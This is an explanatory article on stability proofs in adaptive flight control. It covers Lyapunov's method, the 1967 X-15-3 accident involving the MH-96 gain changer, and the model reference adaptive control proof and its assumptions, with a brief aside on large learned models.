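# Stability guarantees and parameter projection in adaptive control, and what becomes of them in large learned models

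## Feedback, adaptation and what a stability proof shows

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that studies controllers that change their own parameters while they run. Engineers began working on it in the 1950s, mostly for aircraft, because an aircraft responds differently to its controls at different speeds and altitudes, and a controller tuned for one condition can do badly in another. Much of the theory consists of proofs about what can and cannot happen while the parameters are changing. These proofs rely on feedback, several distinct meanings of "stable", and a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892.

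### Feedback loops

A household thermostat is a simple feedback controller. It measures the room's temperature and switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the occupant's setting. The heat changes the next measurement, so the furnace and the room affect each other. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook chapter, defines feedback as dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. A furnace on a timer that burns for twenty minutes in every hour has no feedback. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, describes this "open loop" approach as making a plan and executing it. If somebody opens a window, the timer keeps to its schedule while the thermostat adjusts, because the thermostat responds to the gap between the set and actual temperatures, whatever caused it.

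As FBSwiki notes, badly used feedback can also cause instability, and much of control engineering is about avoiding that. For example, a bather in a shower with a long pipe finds the water cold and turns the tap. Nothing happens, so the bather turns it further, and several seconds later the water scalds. The correction was sensible, but it took effect late because the water had to travel through the pipe.

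*Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a set of lecture slides by a Boeing engineer, begins its aircraft example with roll. Ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, make the aircraft roll about its long axis. To a good approximation, the roll acceleration is a damping coefficient times the current roll rate plus an effectiveness coefficient times the aileron deflection. A flight computer measures the roll rate, compares it with the rate the pilot has commanded, and moves the ailerons to eliminate the difference. This is difficult because both coefficients depend on the flight condition. The same deflection produces less roll in thin air than in dense air, and damage to a wing can change both coefficients instantly.

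### Fixed and adaptive controllers

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. Its state, x, is the information needed to predict its motion, and the control input, u, is the quantity the controller can adjust. In the roll example, x is the roll rate and u is the aileron deflection.

A fixed controller's output changes, but it always follows the same rule, for instance u = −kx, where the engineer has chosen the number k (the gain) in advance. Some aircraft controllers look up k in a table according to speed and altitude, which is called gain scheduling. This lets the gain vary with flight conditions, but engineers still write the table beforehand, and no entry depends on how well the aircraft is currently flying.

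An adaptive controller changes k itself in response to what it measures. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to a 1957 definition, under which an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The paper also records many rival definitions from those years, so the line between adaptive and non-adaptive systems is not perfectly sharp. The practical motive was that constant gains can confine a high-performance aircraft to a small part of the range of speeds and altitudes it could otherwise use. Adaptive gains were meant to make the whole range usable. An X-15 research aircraft that broke up in 1967 was carrying an early controller of this kind.

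"Better performance" needs a standard, and in the designs that matter most here a reference model supplies it. This is a stable system, usually a few lines of computation in the flight computer, whose state x_m shows how the plant ought to respond to a command. For roll, the engineer would build it from what pilots regard as good handling. The tracking error e = x_m − x is the gap between the wanted and the actual state. (Annaswamy and Fradkov define it the other way round, which flips some signs in the equations and changes nothing else.)

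Let θ be an unknown constant of the plant, such as the damping coefficient, and θ̂ the controller's current estimate of it. The parameter error is θ̃ = θ̂ − θ, which nobody can measure because θ is unknown. The adaptive law is the differential equation that determines how θ̂ changes. A designer normally works out a controller that would do the job if θ were known, then replaces θ with θ̂. Annaswamy and Fradkov call this the certainty equivalence principle and point out the difficulty that the controller has to estimate and control at the same time.

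### Why adaptation makes a linear plant behave nonlinearly

A plant with a single state is enough to show the trouble. Take

dx/dt = −x + u + θx + d.

The term −x is a known pull towards zero, θx is a push of unknown strength, and d is a disturbance such as a gust. Let the true θ be 2. With no control and no disturbance, the equation becomes dx/dt = x, and any small deviation grows without limit. Unstable plants also exist in practice. According to lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, the Wright brothers built an aircraft that was unstable but manoeuvrable, and designers still get high performance by building an unstable aircraft and stabilizing it with a control system.

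Now let the controller apply u = −θ̂x, with the aim of holding x at zero. The equation becomes

dx/dt = (1 − θ̂)x + d.

If θ̂ is constant, this is an ordinary linear equation, and any value of θ̂ above 1 stabilizes it. If θ̂ equals 2, the control cancels the unknown push exactly. In an adaptive loop, however, θ̂ changes in response to x. It is therefore a second state of the system, and the term θ̂x is a product of two states. A linear equation can only add states and multiply them by constants, so the loop as a whole is nonlinear even though the plant is still linear.

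Suppose the adaptive law is dθ̂/dt = 10x², a standard choice stated here without derivation for now, with θ̂ starting at 0 and no disturbance. If x starts at 0.1, it climbs to about 0.33 before the estimate has grown enough to bring it back to zero. In a linear loop, doubling the start to 0.2 would double the peak to about 0.66, but here the peak is only about 0.37. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois' *Adaptive Control* work through a very similar plant and also conclude that the loop is nonlinear. They add that the controller now has a memory, because the present estimate depends on the whole history of x.

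This matters because an engineer can tell whether a linear system is stable by computing its eigenvalues and checking the signs of their real parts. An adaptive loop generally has no such test, and usually there is no formula for its solution either.

### What "stable" can mean

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in unless disturbed. The terms below describe different ways the system can behave when it starts a short distance from equilibrium. In each example, the equilibrium is at zero.

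| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The state never exceeds some finite size | dx/dt = x − x³: from a tiny start, x leaves zero and settles at 1 or −1 |
| Stable | A small enough start keeps the state as close to equilibrium as one likes | A frictionless pendulum: a small push gives a small swing, for ever |
| Asymptotically stable | Stable, and the state also returns to equilibrium | dx/dt = −x³: from 1, x reaches 0.1 after about 50 seconds and 0.01 after about 5,000 |
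| Exponentially stable | The state returns at least as fast as a decaying exponential | dx/dt = −x: from 1, x reaches 0.1 after 2.3 seconds and 0.01 after 4.6 |

Boundedness is the weakest of these and the one that adaptive control most often provides. It means that a limit exists, but that limit may be higher than the load at which the wing breaks off.

A system can always return to equilibrium eventually without being stable. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives an example in the plane where every trajectory, except the one that stays at the origin, converges to a single point on a circle. A trajectory that starts just past that point in the direction of motion travels all the way round the circle before it arrives, however small the initial deviation. A proof that the error eventually goes to zero therefore doesn't rule out a large error along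 the way.

The differences also show up under a disturbance. The system dx/dt = 0 is stable because x stays wherever it starts, but under a constant push of 0.01, x rises by 10 every thousand seconds without limit. The same push applied to dx/dt = −x only moves the resting point from 0 to 0.01. FBSwiki describes a stable loop as one in which bounded disturbances give bounded errors, and only the second system fits that description. Under many adaptive laws, the parameter estimate behaves like x in the first system, with nothing to pull it back after a disturbance moves it.

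### Lyapunov's method

Lyapunov's idea was to stop looking for the solution and watch a single number instead. Take dx/dt = −x and define V = x²/2. V is positive everywhere except at x = 0, where it is zero, so it serves as a measure of distance from equilibrium. By the chain rule its rate of change is

dV/dt = x · dx/dt = x · (−x) = −x².

This is negative whenever x is not zero, so V never rises. Therefore x never gets further from zero than it started, and the equilibrium is stable. V also cannot level off above zero. If it stayed above some positive number c, then x² would stay above 2c, and V would fall at a rate of at least 2c until it became negative, which is impossible for a square. So x goes to zero, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. In this example, −x² equals −2V, so V shrinks at a rate proportional to its size and the convergence is exponential.

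The equation here can be solved directly (x decays as e⁻ᵗ), but the argument didn't use the solution. This makes the method useful for systems like the damped pendulum, whose motion, as Tedrake (2024) notes in *Underactuated Robotics*, has no closed-form solution in practice. Tedrake takes the pendulum's total energy as V. Energy falls at a rate equal to the friction coefficient times the square of the angular velocity. That rate is momentarily zero at the top of each swing, but the pendulum can only remain at zero velocity if it is at an equilibrium. Anywhere else, it starts moving and losing energy again. So, without computing a trajectory, we can conclude that the pendulum comes to rest.

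The method does need a model of how the state moves. The calculation takes dx/dt from the plant's equation, so if that equation is wrong, the proof may be correct but it applies to a different plant. Tedrake works through dx/dt = −x + x³ with the same V and finds dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, which is negative only while x lies strictly between −1 and 1. Beyond those points the state grows without bound. Near zero this plant behaves almost exactly like dx/dt = −x, so an engineer who tested it only with small disturbances and left out the cubic term could prove stability from every starting point. The proof would be valid for the simplified equation, but the real plant would become unstable if a large disturbance pushed x above 1 or below −1.

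The model need not be exact. If the cubic term has an unknown coefficient between 3/4 and 3/2, the same V still falls for every value in that range, as long as x stays within about 0.82 of zero. If instead an unknown constant of up to 1/4 in size acts on the plant, Tedrake shows that any state starting within 0.82 of zero stays within that distance. It may not return to zero, since zero may no longer be an equilibrium. The proof requires a limit on how wrong the model can be. For a real machine, the best available guarantee is very often this weaker one, that the state stays inside a region without necessarily settling at its centre.

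The other requirement is a suitable V, and no general recipe produces one. *Determining stability*, a text on velocity fields, calls the search "guess and verify". If a guess fails, the system may still be stable. For one system with two states, Dahleh and colleagues try V = x₁² + a·x₂² and leave a open. The rate of change of V then contains two negative terms and a term in x₁x₂, which can take either sign. Setting a = 4 removes the x₁x₂ term. Designers of adaptive controllers use the same trick, but they choose the adaptive law as well as V. Because the law is part of the system under study, they can pick it to cancel the term they cannot handle.

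### Bounded parameters and bounded behaviour

In an adaptive loop, the plant's state or the controller's estimate might grow without limit, and a bound on one does not guarantee a bound on the other. In the single-state plant, either can stay bounded while the other grows without limit.

Suppose some mechanism keeps θ̂ between 0 and 3 at all times. If θ̂ stays at 0.5, the plant obeys dx/dt = 0.5x, and a deviation of 0.01 grows to 220 within twenty seconds. Bounding the estimate does not guarantee stability here, because the permitted range includes values that do not stabilize the plant. With two or more states, a controller can also destabilize a plant by moving back and forth among gains that would each stabilize it if held constant.

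Suppose θ̂ starts at 2 and rises by one every second forever. In the model, x goes to zero faster than any exponential, even though the parameter is unbounded. On a real plant that responds after a short delay, a gain that grows without limit eventually causes the same problem as in the shower, with much larger overcorrections.

The plant can also behave well when the estimate is wrong. Any constant θ̂ above 1 brings the undisturbed plant to rest. In the two runs described earlier, x returns to zero, but the estimate settles at about 2.05 in one and 2.18 in the other, while the true value is 2. Once x is zero, there is no error signal left to correct the estimate.

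The standard stability proof for model reference adaptive control has the same gap. In Annaswamy and Fradkov's account, V contains both the tracking error and the parameter error, but its rate of change contains only the tracking error. V therefore stops falling once the plant follows its model, even if the parameter estimate is still wrong. The proof shows that both errors stay bounded and that the tracking error converges to zero, provided the plant's equations have the form the designer assumed. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that researchers in the field likewise first make sure that every signal stays bounded, and only then ask whether the parameters converge to their true values.

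For any system that changes its parameters in operation, whether it is an autopilot with one adjustable gain or a neural network with billions of weights, we should ask what we can guarantee about where the parameters will go and what we can guarantee about how the system will behave in the meantime. An answer to one of these questions should not be taken as an answer to the other.

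## The X-15 accident of 1967: adaptation without a stability proof

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that dropped from a B-52 bomber and climbed to the edge of space. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the programme made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and reached Mach 6.7 and 354,200 feet. At the top of its climb the air was too thin for rudders and ailerons to work, so small thrusters called reaction controls turned the aircraft. A pilot went from dense air to almost none and back within minutes, which made the X-15 an obvious candidate for adaptive control. Of the three aircraft, only the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller. This was the MH-96, which Minneapolis-Honeywell had developed for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned military spaceplane.

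### How the MH-96 set its gains

The pilot used the stick to command a rate of rotation from the MH-96. In each axis, a simple reference model computed how that rate should build up. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a gain and sent the result to the actuators that move the control surfaces. This much is ordinary feedback. The adaptive part was a device called the gain changer, which set the gain.

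Because actuators take time to move, a loop of this kind starts to oscillate once its gain is high enough. That point depends on the gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the control surfaces, so if thinner air halves the effectiveness, the gain can double before the oscillation returns. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, an account from NASA's Flight Research Center, Thompson and Welsh explain how the design used this. Always keeping the gain just at the point of oscillation holds the product constant, so the aircraft should respond to the stick in the same way at every altitude, without anyone having to measure the air or write a table of gains.

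To find that point, a filter picked out the part of the control signal near the frequency at which the loop would oscillate. A rectifier turned this into a voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation, and a circuit compared the voltage with a fixed threshold. Motors turned the gain down when the voltage was above the threshold and up when it was below.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reports that pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, and that the difference was clearest during re-entry. Thompson and Welsh attribute this to the high gain in thin air, which damped oscillations before the g forces built up. A pilot can't easily do this by hand, because the frequency of the oscillation changes quickly as the air thickens, and a badly timed correction makes it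 worse. The system could also hold the aircraft's attitude automatically, and it worked the thrusters and the control surfaces from a single stick.

Thompson and Welsh are less enthusiastic about the rest of the flight, where the ratings hardly differed. The gain changer was meant to keep the aircraft's response constant, but pilots did not notice this, since a pilot moves the stick until the aircraft does what he wants. Some had been "bitten" by the system and distrusted it. However, the system had only two persistent failures in 65 flights. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable even after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not control it unaided.

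### What stood in place of a proof

The MH-96 had good ratings and a good reliability record, but Dydek and colleagues note that it had no stability proof. That was normal at the time. In *Adaptive Control - A Perspective*, a 2018 lecture, Åström calls this period "the brave era" and describes its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!"

The design had no stability proof. It assumed that oscillation appears in the monitored band when, and only when, the gain is too high. Thompson and Welsh describe how this assumption could fail in both directions. Turbulence, structural flexing, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some of the monitored frequency, so they could push the gain down when it was not too high. A large, slow signal drove the electronics to their limits and masked any small oscillation, so the gain kept rising until the loop became unstable.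 The oscillation then grew until the actuators were moving as fast as they could, and at that size it sustained itself. Barshi and colleagues list this behavior, called a limit cycle, as a known tendency of the MH-96 at or near maximum gain.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Both failures occurred on the 65th flight of the X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. The clock times here come from Barshi and colleagues, and the description of how the gains behaved comes from the flight data that Thompson and Welsh published.

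The B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip pod began arcing and put noise into the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The probe was on its first high-altitude flight, and management had not required environmental tests of such equipment.

The noise repeatedly drove the gains down and slowed their recovery. In dense air this would have mattered little, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the average gain to control the thrusters, switching them on at the 90 per cent level and off at the 60 per cent level to save fuel. With the gains held down, the thrusters were off for almost the whole unpowered arc through the thin air, and Adams had no instrument that showed this.

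At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. Six seconds later he switched his attitude indicator from its usual mode to one that pilots used only occasionally, for precise tasks. He then rocked the wings for an experiment, banking further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. By the time the aircraft reached its peak altitude, 266,000 feet according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, the nose was about 15 degrees off.

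At 10:33:05 Adams took the left-hand stick, which fired the thrusters directly. Thompson and Welsh think he then misread the attitude indicator and accidentally turned the aircraft further off its heading. The automatic thrusters would have resisted the turn if they had been on. At 10:33:39 he reported that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly". It was soon flying sideways, at 90 degrees to its path, and at 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin.

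During the spin, the large commands and rotation rates masked the signals that normally reduced the gains, so all the gains rose to their maximum. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, in an inverted dive. The air was thickening fast and the pitch gain should have come down, but at 10:34:37 the pitch loop went into a limit cycle. The horizontal stabilizers swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every second and a half. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. Seventeen seconds later, at a little over 60,000 feet, the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

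The gain had a fixed minimum and maximum, but these limits did not prevent the accident. The maximum suited very thin air and was far too high for the denser air into which the aircraft was falling.

### A reconstruction four decades later

Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident in simulation. Their model has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation, and takes its aerodynamic coefficients from flight measurements, wind tunnels and theory. They rebuilt the MH-96 from published descriptions and modelled the pilot as a feedback loop that corrects errors in altitude and speed. When no failure was simulated, these errors generally stayed within 1 per cent of the aircraft's maximum altitude and 3 per cent of its maximum speed.

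Dydek and colleagues then assumed that, 80 seconds into the run, the electrical disturbance had removed 80 per cent of the effectiveness of the right-hand pitch and roll surface. The simulated heading began to drift at once and hovered around 15 degrees between 120 and 200 seconds. Near peak altitude the aircraft left its planned path and fell into a spinning dive, with a limit cycle in the adaptive gain. Unlike in the recorded flight, the wing-rocking manoeuvre stayed within its planned size and the aircraft never came out of the spin. They attribute the second difference to recovery techniques that Adams used and their simulated pilot lacked. They also warn that the model probably stops being accurate soon after the dive begins.

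The simulation does resemble the crash, but that is weak evidence that the assumed failure occurred. Dydek and colleagues say that flight recordings of the crash were not available, and they work from the radio transcript. But Thompson and Welsh had already published recordings, which point to a different mechanism, in which noise lowered the gains and the low gains switched off the thrusters. The simulated aircraft is controlled by an engine, two wing surfaces and a rudder, and has no thrusters. The simulation therefore shows that a crippled surface could produce a similar sequence with this kind of controller, and Dydek and colleagues write only of conditions that "may have led to the crash".

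### A redesign that allows for actuator limits

The same paper replaces the MH-96 with a controller that has a stability proof. This controller combines a conventional design, which has ten sets of gains for ten points along the planned trajectory, with an adaptive correction whose law comes from a Lyapunov argument. The reference model is the behaviour of the undamaged aircraft under the conventional controller, so the adaptive correction is meant to restore that behaviour after a failure. One term in the law pulls the parameters back if their overall size passes a preset limit.

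The design also deals with saturation, in which an actuator reaches its limit and cannot deliver what the controller commands. The aircraft then falls behind its reference model, and an ordinary adaptive law changes the parameters in response, even if they were correct.

The single-state plant shows how large this effect can be. Suppose θ = 2, there is no disturbance, and u is limited to between −1 and 1. Both x and the reference model's state x_m start at 0.9, and the estimate θ̂ starts at the correct value of 2. The controller commands −1.8, but the limit holds u at −1, so x falls more slowly than x_m, which follows dx_m/dt = −x_m. Under the law dθ̂/dt = −10xe, with e = x_m − x (this becomes the earlier 10x² when x_m is zero), saturation alone drives the estimate from 2 to about 5.9.

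The remedy is to calculate the part of the tracking error that saturation caused, e_Δ, and adapt only to the rest. Let v be the input that the controller asked for and u the input that it got. Subtracting the plant's equation from the model's shows that the tracking error e = x_m − x obeys

de/dt = −e + θ̃x − (u − v).

At the start of the example u − v is −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, so e falls below zero, which means that x lies above the model. The controller knows both u and v, so it can compute e_Δ as it runs, starting from zero, from

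de_Δ/dt = −e_Δ − (u − v).

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves, for e_u = e − e_Δ,

de_u/dt = −e_u + θ̃x.

The saturation term has gone. In the example e_u stays at zero, and the estimate stays at 2. (A damaged aircraft is harder, because the effect of the missing input is itself uncertain.)

Dydek and colleagues write that this approach guarantees stability under saturation. For an unstable plant, that guarantee can hold only from some starting points, because the correction protects the parameter estimates but does not raise the actuator's limit. If x starts at 1.1 in the example, the full input of −1 still leaves dx/dt = 0.1, and x grows without limit even though the estimate remains exactly right.

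In the simulation, the new controller flew the mission about as well as the MH-96 when nothing failed. After the 80 per cent loss, it still completed the manoeuvre with little drop in performance, although the actuators spent long periods at or near their limits. The loss reduced the damaged surface's effective deflection from 30 degrees in each direction to 6.

### Would a modern controller have saved the aircraft?

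Dydek and colleagues conclude from these results that with a controller designed today "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception" would have been safe. That goes well beyond the evidence, which is one typical high-altitude mission and one assumed failure. Only the X-15-3 flew with the MH-96, so most of those flights did not use the controller that the new one replaces.

The proof is also limited because it relies on equations linearized about the planned trajectory, and an aircraft flying sideways at Mach 5 is far from that trajectory. The redesign accounts for limits on how far a control surface can move, but in the limit cycle that destroyed the X-15-3, the surfaces were moving as fast as they could. The new controller also measures more of the aircraft's motion and has a better conventional design underneath the adaptive law. Since the 2008 paper compares the two complete controllers,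 it can't show how much of the improvement came from the adaptive law or its proof. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) presents the work more modestly, as a set of "how and what if" scenarios.

Thompson and Welsh list more conventional changes that would have prevented the final oscillation, such as faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. They still partly blame the adaptive system, because it was supposed to work despite practical compromises in the aircraft's design.

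The simulated pilot also cannot misread an instrument, and much of the investigation concerned what Adams saw and felt. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts that the investigation board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo and giving the control room a heading display. NASA reopened the case decades later. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace accident to a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, and says that questions about the failures had lingered.

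Barshi and colleagues, who took part in that review, call the board's point about disorientation speculative. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the boost or the experiments. They put more weight on the attitude indicator, because after Adams took the left-hand stick, his inputs fitted the indicator's usual mode rather than the one he had selected. He had no reliable backup for the failed computer, and his workload was extremely high. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise argue that the electrical, control and instrument failures shaped the decisions that led to the loss of control.

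The controllers on the ground had noisy telemetry and Adams's reports of warning lights, yet they kept telling him that his heading was good, the last time a minute before the spin. Barshi and colleagues think that Adams could very likely have recovered if the controllers had aborted the mission, but they trace the break-up itself to the MH-96's limit cycle, which he could probably have prevented by disengaging the system when he changed sticks.

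## Model reference adaptive control: the proof and its assumptions

While the X-15 was still flying, control theorists were looking for adaptive laws with a proof of stability. They started from the MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1958.

### The MIT rule

The tracking error e depends on the estimate θ̂, so one can try to shrink e²/2 by always moving θ̂ in the direction that reduces it:

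dθ̂/dt = −Γ e (∂e/∂θ̂).

The derivative ∂e/∂θ̂ is the sensitivity, or how much the error changes per unit increase in the estimate. The update is gradient descent on the squared error. It would be safe if the error responded to the estimate immediately, but a plant takes time to respond.

For example, suppose a fan blows on a weight that hangs on a spring, and the weight's displacement y obeys

d²y/dt² + dy/dt + y = u + θφ,

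where φ is the known setting of the fan and θ is the unknown push per unit of setting. The controller applies u = −θ̂φ to hold the weight at zero. The error is then e = −y, and it obeys

d²e/dt² + de/dt + e = θ̃φ.

With θ̂ held constant, e settles at θ̃φ, so the sensitivity is φ. If Γ = 1, the MIT rule becomes dθ̂/dt = −φe. For a constant fan setting, differentiating the error's equation and substituting the rule gives

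d³e/dt³ + d²e/dt² + de/dt + φ²e = 0.

This equation is linear, and the usual test on its coefficients shows that the error decays to zero only if φ² is less than 1. The weight comes to rest at a setting of 0.5, but at a setting of 2 it oscillates, and the oscillation doubles in size about every 1.9 seconds. The estimate keeps changing while the weight is still catching up, so it overshoots, like the bather with the shower tap.

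Annaswamy and Fradkov likewise attribute the rule's instability to the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, called the rule heuristic and noted that even simple systems could become unstable for certain inputs. He proposed deriving the adaptive law by Lyapunov's method instead of choosing a law first and then trying to analyse it. Lindorff and Carroll (1972), in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, credit Rang, Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks with the first adaptive laws that guaranteed global stability, meaning stability from any starting point.

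### The proof for one state

Take the single-state plant without a disturbance, dx/dt = −x + u + θx, and the reference model dx_m/dt = −x_m + r, where r is the command. The controller applies u = r − θ̂x. If θ̂ were equal to θ, the plant would behave exactly like the model. With no limit on the actuator, the error equation from the saturation example becomes

de/dt = −e + θ̃x.

The term θ̃x is the difficulty, because θ̃ is unknown. With V = e²/2, the rate of change is dV/dt = −e² + θ̃xe, and the second term can have either sign. The remedy is to include the parameter error in V:

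V = e²/2 + θ̃²/(2Γ).

Since θ is constant, θ̃ changes at the same rate as θ̂. Therefore

dV/dt = −e² + θ̃ [xe + (1/Γ) dθ̂/dt].

Everything inside the bracket is either measurable or under the designer's control. The choice

dθ̂/dt = −Γxe

makes the bracket zero, so its unknown multiplier θ̃ no longer matters. What remains is

dV/dt = −e².

We can't compute V while the plant is running because it contains the unknown θ̃, but the controller doesn't use its value, and the proof only requires that V exist.

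The new law is also a form of gradient descent. The squared error e²/2 changes at the rate −e² + θ̃xe, whose derivative with respect to θ̂ is xe. The Lyapunov law therefore adjusts θ̂ to reduce this rate, while the MIT rule adjusts θ̂ to reduce the squared error itself. On this plant, when θ̂ is nearly right, the sensitivity in the MIT rule is a delayed and smoothed copy of x. The Lyapunov law uses x directly, which removes the lag.

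Because V never rises, both e and θ̃ stay bounded. If the plant starts in the same state as the reference model, |e| can never exceed the initial |θ̃| divided by the square root of Γ. With Γ = 10 and an initial parameter error of 2, this bound is about 0.63. A larger gain lowers the bound, and the proof sets no upper limit on the gain.

### Barbalat's lemma

The proof so far shows that the tracking error stays bounded, but not that it goes to zero. The argument that worked for dx/dt = −x fails here because V stops falling whenever e is zero.

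V falls at the rate e² and cannot fall below zero, so the integral of e² over all time is at most the initial value of V. A finite integral alone does not guarantee that e² goes to zero. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) gives a counterexample made of triangular spikes, each one unit high, with areas 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on. The total area is finite, about 2.718, but the spikes continue forever, becoming narrower and steeper.

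By Barbalat's lemma, a uniformly continuous function goes to zero if its integral converges to a finite limit. A bounded slope is enough for uniform continuity. The integral of e² is finite, so it remains to bound the slope of e², which is 2e(de/dt). V bounds e and θ̃, and x = x_m − e is bounded as long as the command is, so the error equation bounds de/dt. Therefore e² goes to zero and the plant eventually follows its model, but the lemma doesn't bound how long this takes.

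### The estimate need not reach the true value

Set the command and x_m to zero, so that e = −x. With θ = 2 and Γ = 10, the loop is

dx/dt = (1 − θ̂)x and dθ̂/dt = 10x².

In this system, 5x² + (θ̂ − 1)²/2 is constant, because its rate of change is 10x²(1 − θ̂) + 10x²(θ̂ − 1), which is zero. If the system starts at x = 1 and θ̂ = 0, the constant is 5.5. As θ̂ rises to 1, x climbs to about 1.05, and after that x falls to zero. Once x is zero, (θ̂ − 1)² must equal 11, so θ̂ settles at 1 + √11, or about 4.32, although the true value is 2.

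The estimate ends further from the true value than it began, with an error of 2.32 instead of 2. This is consistent with the proof because V combines the tracking error and the parameter error. V falls from 0.70 to 0.27, even though the part from the parameter error rises from 0.20 to 0.27.

The runs that began at x = 0.1 and x = 0.2 settled at 2.05 and 2.18, close to the true value of 2 only by coincidence. When x starts small, the estimate settles about as far above 1 as it started below it, and these runs started at θ̂ = 0. A run from x = 0.1 and θ̂ = 0.5 settles at 1.59.

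An engineer therefore shouldn't treat an autopilot's θ̂ as a measurement of the aircraft, even if the aircraft is flying well. But a command that keeps varying in a rich enough way can make the estimate converge to the true value.

### Many states and many parameters

The same argument works when x is a list of n states. Suppose the plant obeys

dx/dt = Ax + b(u + θᵀφ(x)),

where the matrix A and the column b are known, φ(x) is a list of known functions, and θ is a list of unknown constants. The model is dx_m/dt = Ax_m + br, and the controller applies u = r − θ̂ᵀφ(x). The error equation becomes

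de/dt = Ae + bθ̃ᵀφ(x).

In the one-state proof, e² was a suitable measure of the tracking error because the term −e pulled e straight towards zero. With several states, the components of the error can feed one another, and the sum of their squares may rise for a while even if the model is stable. The designer therefore looks for a weighted measure eᵀPe that always falls when θ̃ is zero. The weights come from the Lyapunov equation

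AᵀP + PA = −Q,

where the designer chooses Q, a symmetric positive definite matrix (one for which eᵀQe is positive unless e is zero). Lindorff and Carroll cite Lyapunov's theorem that a unique positive definite P exists exactly when A is stable. With

V = eᵀPe + θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃ and dθ̂/dt = −Γφ(x)eᵀPb,

the terms in θ̃ cancel as before, leaving dV/dt = −eᵀQe. Setting A = −1, b = 1, P = 1 and φ(x) = x recovers the one-state law.

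On the weight and fan, this law repairs the MIT rule. Taking Q as the identity matrix and Γ as 1 gives

dθ̂/dt = −φ(e/2 + de/dt).

The added term de/dt responds to the error's rate of change, which compensates for the weight's delay. The loop is now stable at every constant fan setting, including the setting of 2 that made the MIT rule unstable. It still becomes more oscillatory as φ grows, because the oscillations get faster while their decay rate hardly changes. Lindorff and Carroll describe the same tendency as step commands get larger, and report modified laws that add damping.

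### Where each assumption enters

The proof relies on seven assumptions. The table shows where the proof uses each one and what dV/dt becomes if that assumption fails. The row for the matching assumption uses the matrix form, and the others use the single-state plant.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | dV/dt without it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear parameterization: the unknown part of the plant is θᵀφ(x) | Error equation: the mismatch is θ̃ times a known signal | −e² + e[f(x, θ̂) − f(x, θ) − θ̃ ∂f/∂θ̂], for an unknown part f(x, θ) and a gradient law |
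| Matching: the uncertainty enters through the same channel as u | Choice of u: it can cancel the unknown push | −eᵀQe − 2eᵀPw, where w is the part of the push that u cannot reach |
| Known sign of the input gain b | Adaptive law: its sign makes the bracket cancel | −e² + 2bθ̃xe, if b is negative and the designer assumed it was positive |
| Measured state | Adaptive law: it multiplies x by e | −e² + θ̃(xe − z), where z is the signal used in place of xe |
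| Constant parameters | Derivative of V: θ̃ changes at the same rate as θ̂ | −e² − θ̃(dθ/dt)/Γ |
| No disturbance | Error equation: it contains no d | −e² − ed |
| No unmodelled dynamics | Plant equation: the commanded input v acts at once | −e² − e(u − v), where u is the input that the plant receives |

In every row, dV/dt gains a term that can be positive, so the proof no longer guarantees stability, though the loop may still be stable.

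Linear parameterization requires only that the unknown constants enter linearly, so φ can contain x², sin x or any other known function. If the constants enter nonlinearly, the mismatch f(x, θ̂) − f(x, θ) depends on the unknown θ in a way that no adaptive law can cancel exactly. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe methods for functions that are convex in θ, meaning that their graphs lie above their tangents. The leftover bracket then has a known sign, so it pushes V down when e has one sign and up when e has the other. An extra control term and a different adaptation direction deal with the harmful case, provided the designer knows a bounded set that contains θ. Annaswamy and Fradkov give neural networks as typical examples of nonlinear parameterization, and warn that the hidden layers of deep networks may break the convexity that these methods need.

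The proof assumes constant parameters, although the theory began with aircraft whose coefficients change with altitude. It can still accommodate an isolated change. If wing damage suddenly alters θ, V jumps to a new finite value and then falls as before. If θ changes continuously, however, the extra term can keep pushing V up, particularly when e is already small. Lindorff and Carroll report that some designers could ignore this term, but only under restrictive conditions on how the plant varies. Others altered the adaptation law to pull the estimate back, which kept the errors bounded, though they might no longer go to zero.

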